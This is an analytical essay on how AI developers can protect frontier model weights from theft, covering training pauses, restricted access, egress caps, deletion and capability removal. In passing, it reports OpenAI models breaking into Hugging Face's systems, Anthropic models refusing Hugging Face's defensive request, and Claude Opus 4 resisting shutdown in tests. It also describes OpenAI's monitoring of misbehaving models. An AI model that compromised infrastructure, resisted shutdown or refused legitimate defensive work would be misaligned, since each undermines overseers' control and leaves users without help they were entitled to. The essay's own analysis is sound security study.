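The safeguards OpenAI specified on 1 September also fail to address theft fully. OpenAI named two routes to severe harm that it had to cover for a model of Astra's ability: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. The first route includes thieves, but the protections OpenAI described against misuse were refusals, automated filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts. In tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor,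 GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement for a product, but it gives no protection once someone has the weights. The framework had said that the approach to Critical models must withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company, so a full standard would presumably deal with theft directly.

No such standard has appeared. OpenAI had expected to make an update before any model became Critical. This was not quite a promise, but outsiders had little else to rely on. More than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI was still working out how to codify its new practices. In mid-November it rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, using the same High and Critical levels as before. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework since.

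OpenAI has published a series of separate accounts of its practices. The latest, *Managing frontier AI risk*, appeared on 18 November and divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. It can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job.

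These reviews may prove more useful than the old halt rule because the company has to carry them out for every model, including those that nobody has declared Critical. They are weaker in that a review at the end of the research stage comes too late to prevent a model from becoming dangerous, and worth stealing, during that stage. The proposal for safety documentation before each large training run would fix this if OpenAI makes it binding and has the documentation cover the security of the weights.

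### How long a pause would have to last

OpenAI needed between two and six weeks to make its training environment what it judged safe enough to continue, then another eleven days when that judgement proved wrong. Protecting weights from a state would take far longer. Karnofsky says it may take years, and the draft SL5 standard's plan would take until 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months.

Those dates imply a very long pause. If the option becomes available at the end of 2028 and a developer then takes the full six months, a pause that began in December 2026 would last about two and a half years. If it becomes available at the end of 2029, the pause would last about three and a half years. Both figures assume that the project meets its target and that the developer has done the preparatory work in the meantime.

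These estimates are less independent than they look, because they all come from a small group of people who use RAND's scale and know one another's work. Each of them also has some reason to give a long figure. Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic should drop a commitment to pause, and people who want governments to spend money on security have a better case if the work sounds slow. But the need for new chips and buildings is a reason to expect a long timeline regardless of who makes the estimate.

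None of these figures is for SL4, the level at which a developer might reasonably end its pause. The leading companies have moved up the scale slowly so far, but they kept training models while they did. A company that put its best engineers on security could presumably move faster, but nobody has shown how much faster.

Security work can take weeks or years, depending on what it involves. OpenAI's engineers could do most of the work themselves by changing software and network settings and moving jobs into new environments, and stopping those jobs directly sped it up. If a developer is waiting for a chip maker to finish a secure design or for builders to finish a data centre, pausing training still prevents a more dangerous checkpoint, but it doesn't make the security arrive any sooner, and the company pays for the pause throughout the wait.

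Doing the slow work in advance would therefore shorten such a pause. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Sella Nevo proposes that the American government organise this work. Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weight protection, argues that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be "years away" from being able to do it. Companies won't close the gap by themselves, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

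The programme would run for two to three years under the White House, with the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies taking part. The government would share technology that protects hardware from tampering, including some it has so far kept to itself. Its researchers would develop ways to find and replace insecure code in the enormous amount of software that AI companies rely on. The government would also help companies vet employees with sensitive access, which might require changes to employment law. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real insiders' credentials.

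These exercises would also help developers decide when to end a pause. OpenAI decided for itself in August that its environment was ready, then discovered in September that it was not. A test attack by people with the skills of a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to pass by mistake.

The government would first pay for small pilot sites that could run finished models but not pretrain new ones. Among other uses, these sites would provide "emergency" secure hosting for models that turn out after training to need it. Full-scale, government-owned secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

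The pilot sites address the weakness of a training pause most directly. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a finished model could stop training, move the weights to a pilot site and keep using the model there on a small scale. The existing checkpoint would then be safer long before the developer could resume training. The essay does not say whether the sites could also handle reinforcement learning, which involves running a model and changing its weights. If they could, a developer might be able to continue some of the work that OpenAI had to stop. Pretraining a successor would still have to wait for the larger centres.

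Nevo wants the government to develop these tools without necessarily requiring anyone to use them immediately, and points out that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. This is probably the strongest argument for the proposal, and it makes the proposal easier to accept than a pause. But a programme that takes two to three years can't help a developer whose model has already crossed a threshold. It can only shorten a later pause, and only if the government starts before an emergency makes the spending easy to justify.

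## Restricting who and what can reach the model

A developer that pauses training still has its dangerous model. It can keep using that model at lower risk by letting fewer people, machines and outside companies reach it. Limits on customers mainly prevent misuse. Protection against theft depends much more on limiting access by the developer's own staff and systems.

### Limited release

Customers who pay to use a model never receive its weights. Withholding the model prevents them from misusing it, but someone can still steal the weights.

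Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, August 2026). Customers can't misuse Model 2 because they don't have access to it, but a thief would probably value its weights at least as highly as those of Anthropic's weaker products.

Withholding a model reduces the chance of theft if it keeps the weights in fewer places. Copies of a popular model run on many machines, often in other companies' data centres. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists older Claude models running on Anthropic's own service and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Versions for national security customers run on two classified Amazon clouds. Each extra host adds administrators, buildings and network connections that a thief might exploit.

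The risk of weight theft depends more on how many hosts hold the weights than on how many customers use the model. A model sold to millions of people from one well-guarded site might be harder to steal than one offered to 50 organisations through four companies' clouds.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They could reach the model in four ways and were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

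Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because attackers could use the same ability. It wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before it sold models of this class widely. Anthropic added in the system card for Mythos Preview that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The hosting arrangements are consistent with misuse being the reason. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the limited release did little to reduce the number of companies serving it. It probably did reduce the number of running copies, because serving 50 organisations takes less computing power than serving the public.

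Limited release can also make theft more attractive. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights had just risen significantly. This is plausible, since a criminal group or a foreign government could not rent the model, and Anthropic had published detailed evidence of the model's capabilities. But the added incentive lasts only as long as the developer's lead. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many competitors to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

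The restriction on use failed almost immediately. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have gained access, but offered no direct evidence.

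The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from Anthropic's August risk report that appears to be the same one. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

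Nobody took the weights. The key let the contractors send prompts to the model but not copy its weights. This is some evidence that a developer can lose control of who uses a model without losing the weights. It also means that limiting the number of customers is a poor substitute for securing the machines that store the weights.

### One set of weights, two levels of access

By 12 June, Anthropic was selling a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 remained invitation-only. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 has filters that block a wider range of requests. A thief who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 without the filters. The invitation list limits who can use the unfiltered model, but not which machines hold its weights.

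OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it released Astra widely but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the testers included the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend the abilities to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It was worried that attackers might misuse the model and that the model might take unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI said some of its test results reflected Daybreak Blue access rather than "the default production configuration", which suggests that testers and ordinary customers use the same model with different settings. If so, this limit also wouldn't restrict someone who stole the weights.

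Developers can at least withdraw a model from customers quickly. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

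Switching off customer access stops misuse through the product immediately. To reduce the chance of theft, Anthropic would also have had to remove the weights from the machines that held them, which it did not mention doing in its statement. A developer that wants to use withdrawal as an emergency security measure needs a plan for removing the weights, including at its cloud partners.

Limited release deprives many people who defend computer systems of useful tools. Within about two months, Anthropic's initial partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, but Project Glasswing had only about 200, even after adding 150 in June. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI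 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Hugging Face had already faced this problem that summer. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems, it tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused, and it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

### Fewer people and fewer machines

Most of the protection against theft has to come from inside the company. An engineer who uses a model to write code doesn't need access to its weights any more than a customer does. The people who train the model or run the machines that serve it often do need access, but the developer can make that group smaller and supervise it more closely.

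Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule called two-party control. Employees who need the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must approve the request, and the permission expires after a limited time. An intruder who takes over one employee's account can't reach the weights without also deceiving or recruiting someone else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made a related change, cutting back "standing privileges", which are permissions that people and programs keep even when they aren't using them.

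Both companies have also restricted their own staff's early use of new models. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of Mythos Preview before making it widely available inside the company on 24 February. OpenAI introduced a period of restricted use for Astra models, along with tests that a model must pass before more employees can use it as a coding agent. The companies wanted to know whether the models would behave badly on internal systems. Any protection against theft is a side effect, and a 24-hour delay provides very little.

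Encryption protects stored checkpoints only if the keys are protected too. The weights may fill many hard drives, but a typical key is 32 bytes, short enough to copy onto a scrap of paper, so limits on large transfers can't stop someone from stealing it. The developer has to keep the keys away from the people and machines that hold the encrypted files, so that a thief can't get both in a single breach. Decrypted weights on running machines need separate protection.

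The strictest measure is to keep the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any other. A thief who breaks into the company's email or an employee's laptop would then still need physical access or an accomplice inside to reach the weights. But the developer can't serve customers directly from such a network, and researchers can no longer download software or move data freely.

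In August, OpenAI chose a less strict form of isolation that allowed research to continue. It cut its riskier jobs off from the internet and arranged its systems so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. This protection depends on the software that enforces the boundaries, so OpenAI was also investing in automated tools to test those boundaries continuously with simulated attacks.

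Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks. Its progress since then suggests that this is hard. In the May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it postponed the first phase of a project on isolated research from mid-May to the end of September. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

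By 19 October Anthropic had built a prototype of its main research workflows under "extreme security practices", and was running jobs in it to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. This is real progress for five months' work, but Anthropic said it had not given physical security the same focus, and isolating a network doesn't stop someone who can walk into the building and copy a drive.

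### Limiting how fast data can leave

A developer that can't disconnect its machines can limit how much data they send out. Anthropic calls these limits egress bandwidth controls. The weights are far larger than the text a model sends to its users, so a limit that customers never notice can greatly slow a thief down.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. If data could flow out at 10 million bits a second, the whole file would take 800,000 seconds to leave, or a little over nine days. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic publishes neither its limits on outgoing data nor the size of its models.

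| Cap on outgoing data | Time for a one-terabyte file to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 billion bits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 billion bits a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 million bits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 million bits a second | 9 days |
| 1 million bits a second | 93 days |

The thief can shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight, for example, halves the size of the file and often leaves the model nearly as capable. He can also copy from several sites at once, so a cap protects best when few sites hold the weights. If ten sites each hold a copy and each has a cap of 10 million bits a second, he can take a different tenth of the file from each and have all of it in less than a day.

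The developer can't set the cap lower than its legitimate traffic. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 million bits a second. If the cap were set at that rate, a thief who used all of the capacity would need just under three days to take the weights. If the developer served only 1% as much text and lowered the cap to match, the theft would take more than nine months. Limited release can therefore slow theft if the developer also lowers the cap. Research traffic is harder to cap because engineers often have good reasons to move large files.

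A cap only slows a theft, so somebody has to notice it before it is complete. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits until stealing the weights "before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had compromised much of its system. It described the controls it had in May 2025 as preliminary. Setting them up had also required it to learn how data normally left its systems, which made unusual transfers easier to detect.

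Developers can't assume they will detect a breach. The contractors' route to Mythos Preview stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic about it. A large transfer of data should be much easier to detect than a few unauthorised prompts, but if a theft went unnoticed for that long, a cap that delayed it by nine days would not be enough. The cap also would not stop a thief who carried the weights out on a drive, or an administrator with the authority to raise it.

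### Whether the caps were worth the effort

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gives a mixed verdict on Anthropic's push to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. He believes it made the company build up its security capacity faster, which he considers good. Much of the effort went into egress controls, which he calls "a pretty good bet" and a reasonable use of energy, while accepting that others might disagree.

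He worries that the company may have neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack, not just theft of the weights. He also doubts that protecting the weights is necessarily the most valuable security work, and takes some responsibility for having emphasised it in the past. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the less demanding reading of its ASL-3 standard even without the caps.

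Anthropic's later choices fit this view. In May 2026 it postponed the isolation project to put the people and money into a long list of basic improvements. It says in the roadmap that security depends on the weakest link and that it has to get "a large number of small things right". It aims to finish a strong majority of the list by July 2027.

The caps help because they work at the last stage of a theft, when the attacker has to get the file out. Basic security tries to close thousands of possible ways in, and a determined attacker needs only one that the company has missed. A cap slows the theft no matter how the attacker reached the file over the network. But if the surrounding systems are weak, an intruder can easily take control of the equipment that enforces the cap and turn it off. Karnofsky's worry about the basics therefore seems justified for a company at or just below SL3, but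 it is a reason to improve basic security while keeping the caps.

### What internal restriction costs

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best public evidence of the drawbacks of restricting access. The restrictions had much the same effect as a pause for researchers whose Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August to be moved into more secure environments.

Monitoring uses compute for as long as the models run. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though it said the figure varied substantially between kinds of work. At that rate, if the company had 100 chips, it could run the models on about 83 and would need the other 17 for monitoring.

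The overhead comes from checking everything the models do. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI built this monitoring to catch misbehaving models, so the 20% goes mainly toward containing a model and adds little protection against theft.

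The measures aimed more directly at theft take staff time. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025. Two-party control adds a delay whenever someone needs the weights, and isolated networks would slow much more of the company's work. Anthropic's prototype should eventually show by how much, but the company's October update gave no figures.

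These controls still burden a company less than a long pause in training would, because it can keep selling and studying the model. A developer can also take on the burden gradually, starting with the lighter controls and adding others as its models become more dangerous.

### Who can still take the weights

Trusted insiders remain the hardest group to stop because some people need access to train the model, repair the machines and maintain the security software. Two-party control makes it difficult for one of them to act alone, but a colleague who approves dozens of legitimate requests may stop checking them closely. Two employees could also collude while meeting every formal requirement.

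Monitoring is meant to catch what the approvals miss, but in August 2026, according to rud.is, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of models on its sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI systems checking them for suspicious behaviour by both people and models. That would make it harder for an insider to steal the weights unnoticed, but Anthropic would have to trust whoever runs the new monitoring system.

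Insiders may also work for the companies that host the model. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent security, including approval by more than one person, protection against insiders and regular test attacks. But a cloud company's employees answer to their employer, which may develop competing models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique from 2025, pointed out that the ASL-3 standard covers corporate spies, who could include some at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

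States can defeat several of these measures at once. An intelligence agency can recruit both the person who requests access and the person who approves it, or place its own agent in a data centre. It can take an encrypted checkpoint now and wait for a chance to get the key. Even a cap that stretches a theft over 93 days may not deter an agency prepared to spend years on an operation, if it can keep the transfer hidden.

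Restriction still means that such an operation takes more resources, and it gives the developer more chances to detect it. Its value against states depends on how strictly the developer is willing to limit access. Karnofsky's alternative to a long pause was to deploy models "only in very limited settings", and the limited releases of 2026 were much less strict. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through three other companies' clouds, and OpenAI put Astra on general sale two days after declaring it Critical.

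## Deleting checkpoints or removing the dangerous capability

Restricting access makes the weights harder to steal, but a patient attacker could still take them. A developer can go further by deleting the weights or building the model so that a stolen copy is less dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made deletion the fallback when no interim security measure was good enough. No leading developer appears to have announced that it deleted a frontier model for this reason, so the best evidence comes from companies that took milder measures.

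### Finding every copy

A large model's weights exist in many places. The training run saves checkpoints at intervals, and backup systems may copy these to another site. Researchers often keep their own versions for experiments. Once staff or customers start using the model, every group of machines that serves it holds the weights, and some of those machines may belong to a cloud company.

Deleting a model does not affect other models derived from it, which may have the same dangerous capability. These include fine-tuned versions, which are the original model after further training, and distilled models, which are separate, usually smaller models that the developer has trained on the original's outputs. The developer has to test each one and decide what to do with it.

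The developer first has to stop every job that might save a new copy. It then finds the existing copies, using storage records, job logs and information from its cloud partners, and erases them. Ordinary deletion isn't enough, because it usually removes only the entry that tells the computer where to find a file, and the data stays on the drive until something overwrites it. If the developer has encrypted every copy, destroying the encryption keys is quicker, because it makes all the copies unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. This fails if someone saved a decrypted copy or kept a key.

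Checking the result is the hardest part, because a search can't prove that no copies are left. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026 while locking down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 23 July staff had reported shutting down every job that used this family of models, and the company had locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and running of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, a little-used one that the first sweep had missed.

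This search should have been easy because only a few employees had used the model, it had no customers, and outside security experts were helping with the investigation. A company trying to delete a released model would have to search far more machines and rely on its partners' assurances about some of them.

OpenAI has not said that it deleted the research model. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and Forlini also reported the deactivation in *Fortune*. In late August OpenAI referred to "quarantining" the weights. According to the technical report, the company also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. New keys protect the files from anyone who had obtained only the old keys, but not from anyone who had already copied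 the files as well.

### What survives deletion

Deleting a checkpoint does not affect copies that have already been stolen. If an intruder copies the weights and the developer then deletes them, the intruder has the only copy. The developer can no longer use the model to learn what the intruder could do with it, or to find and fix software flaws that the intruder might use it to exploit. A developer that suspects a theft therefore has a good reason to keep the weights.

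The developer also still has the means to make the model again, and a thief might too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. These "algorithmic insights" include model designs, ways of preparing data, and methods for improving a model after its initial training. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

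Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights. Protecting the insights from highly capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A developer that deletes a model because it can't protect the weights therefore still has the insights, which are even harder to protect.

An insight can be more valuable than any single set of weights, because a thief can use it to build many models. But building them takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately. The value of deletion therefore depends on the attacker. A criminal group that could have run a stolen copy probably can't train a frontier model, so deletion may stop it completely. A state with large data centres may be able to train one, in which case deletion only delays it and makes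 it spend more money.

That cost falls every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend has continued and the price of computing stays the same, repeating a $200 million training run would cost about $70 million after one year and $25 million after two.

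The developer benefits from the same trend. If it deleted a model in December 2026 and waited two and a half years for SL5 to become available, it could then retrain the model with about a thirteenth of the original computing power. The bigger loss would be the years without the model. By the time the developer had retrained it, competitors would probably have a model at least as capable, and customers might have little interest in the old one.

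Deletion also has to be paired with a pause in training, because a developer that continues training similar models will soon have another dangerous checkpoint to protect.

### Rolling back or storing the model

A developer has several options short of deleting everything.

| Response | What a thief could still take | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate the model | Any stored copy | Use of the model until it restarts it |
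| Keep one encrypted copy offline | One set of drives, if he can also get the key | Quick access to the model |
| Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | A weaker model that he could train further | The training since that checkpoint |
| Delete every checkpoint | Code, data and know-how | The whole training run |

Deactivation by itself protects very little. It takes the decrypted weights off the running machines, but leaves the stored copies where they were.

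Rolling back means deleting the recent checkpoints and keeping one from before the dangerous ability appeared. This is much cheaper than starting again, but the earlier checkpoint may need only a little more training to gain the same ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques applied after the initial training can produce large gains at low cost. A thief who knew those techniques could use them on a stolen copy of the earlier checkpoint to recover the ability. Before treating that checkpoint as safe, the developer should give a test copy the kind of extra training a thief might use and see what it can do.

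With offline storage, the developer keeps one encrypted copy of the weights on drives disconnected from any network and erases the rest. It stores the key elsewhere, and can split the key among several people so that none of them can decrypt the copy alone. The developer can restore the model once it has a secure place to run it, or lend the model to investigators at a protected site.

Weights stored offline can still be stolen by insiders or in a physical break-in, and a foreign intelligence agency might manage both. Deletion is safer if a state would badly want the model and the developer has no further use for it. In most other cases offline storage seems better, because it gives much of the same protection and the developer can reverse it. OpenAI's quarantine came close to this, although the company described the storage as restricted, which may not mean offline.

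### Reasons to keep the weights

A dangerous model is often worth studying, and deleting it rules out further experiments. The developer can keep records of what the model wrote and did, and OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident drew heavily on such records, but a developer can't learn from them how the model would behave under new conditions. That requires running the model. After the incident, for example, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

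In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it put into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, models might have interests that matter morally, and some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

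In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it was about to be taken offline. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no other option. A policy of deleting dangerous models might encourage such behaviour in the models most capable of it. This is speculative, and Anthropic also wants to train models to respond to retirement more calmly, but keeping a stored copy would make the problem less acute.

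The promise was hard to reconcile with the deletion clause in Anthropic's policy, which stayed in force until February 2026. For about three months, Anthropic was committed both to deleting any model it could not adequately protect and to preserving every model it had released or used significantly internally, with no exception for dangerous models. If it could not protect a model, it could have kept both promises only by discovering this before the model's release or significant internal use.

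Anthropic can preserve a model without keeping it on connected machines, so an encrypted copy in a vault would satisfy the commitment. Anthropic sometimes does more. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 dates from March 2024, so a thief would gain little by taking it. Continued access to a model with serious hacking ability would be much riskier, and Anthropic has not promised to keep every retired model available.

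Anthropic called preservation "a small and low-cost first step". Storage is cheap, but keeping a dangerous model secure for the lifetime of the company could cost far more than the drives. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment also ends if Anthropic does, and suggested arranging for someone else to hold any weights that were still unsafe to release. Without such an arrangement, a failing company might have to decide what to do with its most dangerous models while losing the staff who guarded them.

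### Training a model without the dangerous ability

Developers can instead keep the model but remove the ability that makes its theft so dangerous. Much of the research concerns open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, but it applies equally to stolen ones. In both cases, the removal has to survive fine-tuning by someone who wants to bring the ability back.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous capability from Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown steadily as Moonshot trained it beyond its predecessor, K3. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general coding tasks.

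It then compared the released model with a checkpoint trained on the full material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run any code the model supplied. The checkpoint solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%.

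*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same test. The new training had added about 57 percentage points, and leaving out the security material removed less than a sixth of that gain. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, which might matter in a long attack where every step has to work, but anyone who obtains it still has a very capable hacking tool. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker could download something better instead.

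The small effect makes sense if most of the skill comes from being good at programming. A model that can repair complicated code already has much of the skill needed to break it. Moonshot also started from K3's existing base, so it could not remove anything K3 had learned during pretraining. To make the comparison, it had to train the more dangerous checkpoint as well, and a developer worried about theft would need to protect or delete that checkpoint.

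Removal looks more promising in biology, where a model needs specific facts that it is less likely to work out from general skill. Researchers have tried three main methods. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose the unwanted knowledge. Filtering leaves the material out of the training data. Suppression also uses filtered data, but periodically trains the model during pretraining to be worse at predicting the unwanted text.

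Unlearning is the only one of these that a developer can apply after discovering a problem, but it is the weakest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which reversing data filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute than reversing changes made after pretraining.

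*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering material that could help with biological weapons out of a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for the whole training. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach the material back for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. But none of the defences tested, including filtering, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents to consult while it answered.

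That combined attack is a serious problem for anyone relying on filtering to limit the harm from stolen weights, because a thief can fine-tune his copy as much as he likes and give it any documents he can collect. Filtering would be a bigger obstacle to a small group with no expertise and few useful documents than to a state weapons programme, which may have both.

Suppression makes relearning even harder. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker would need for the model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with one billion weights, the attacker needed more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Larger models also had a better trade-off between resisting the attack and keeping their other knowledge.

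These multiples are impressive, but the attacks still require little training. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, for example, 300 million tokens is 0.003% of that, and 20 times as many is still only 0.06%. A state that had stolen the weights could easily pay for either. Finding enough good text may be harder. It is also unclear how far the results apply to frontier models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly 3,000 times the size of the model used to get the 20-fold figure.

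The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

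Filtering and suppression both have to begin before the developer knows exactly what the model will be able to do. If tests reveal a dangerous ability in a finished model, the developer can use these methods only by training a new one, and must still lock away or delete the original. Filtering may add less than 1% to the computing cost, but the developer has to pay for almost the whole training run again.

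Some developers also want to keep the dangerous ability. Without its hacking skill, Mythos Preview would have been far less useful to Anthropic's partners. A developer could train one model with the ability for trusted users and another without it for everyone else. This would reduce the damage if someone stole the public version, but the developer would still need to protect the trusted users' version from theft.

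## Proceeding while security is below the recommended level

A developer that doesn't pause, lock its model away, delete it or weaken it accepts some risk that someone will steal it. All the leading companies already accept this risk to some degree, since none of them appears to have security that would stop theft by a state.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for deciding whether to proceed. The rules draw on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk from other developers' models. If a criminal can download an equally dangerous model for free, he gains little by stealing another.

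### OpenAI's escape clause

An escape clause lets a developer relax its requirements if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as biology or hacking if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without similar protection. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports its claim that they are.

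These conditions are easier to apply to products than to weights. OpenAI can buy access to a competitor's chatbot and see which requests it refuses, but it can't easily find out how the competitor guards its data centres. Even if it could, it would have to show that its own security was better, and disclosing the details might help a thief. It's also unclear whether the clause covers security, because the framework includes security controls among a model's safeguards in one passage but lists the two separately in others.

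The condition about overall risk is also harder to meet than it looks. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each faces an independent 10% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that thieves steal at least one of the models is 19%, so the second company adds nine percentage points to the risk, nearly as much as the first company's ten. A competitor's poor security is therefore a weak excuse for a company's own. The excuse is much stronger once the competitor has published its weights or a thief has sold them widely, because a second model of the same ability then adds little risk.

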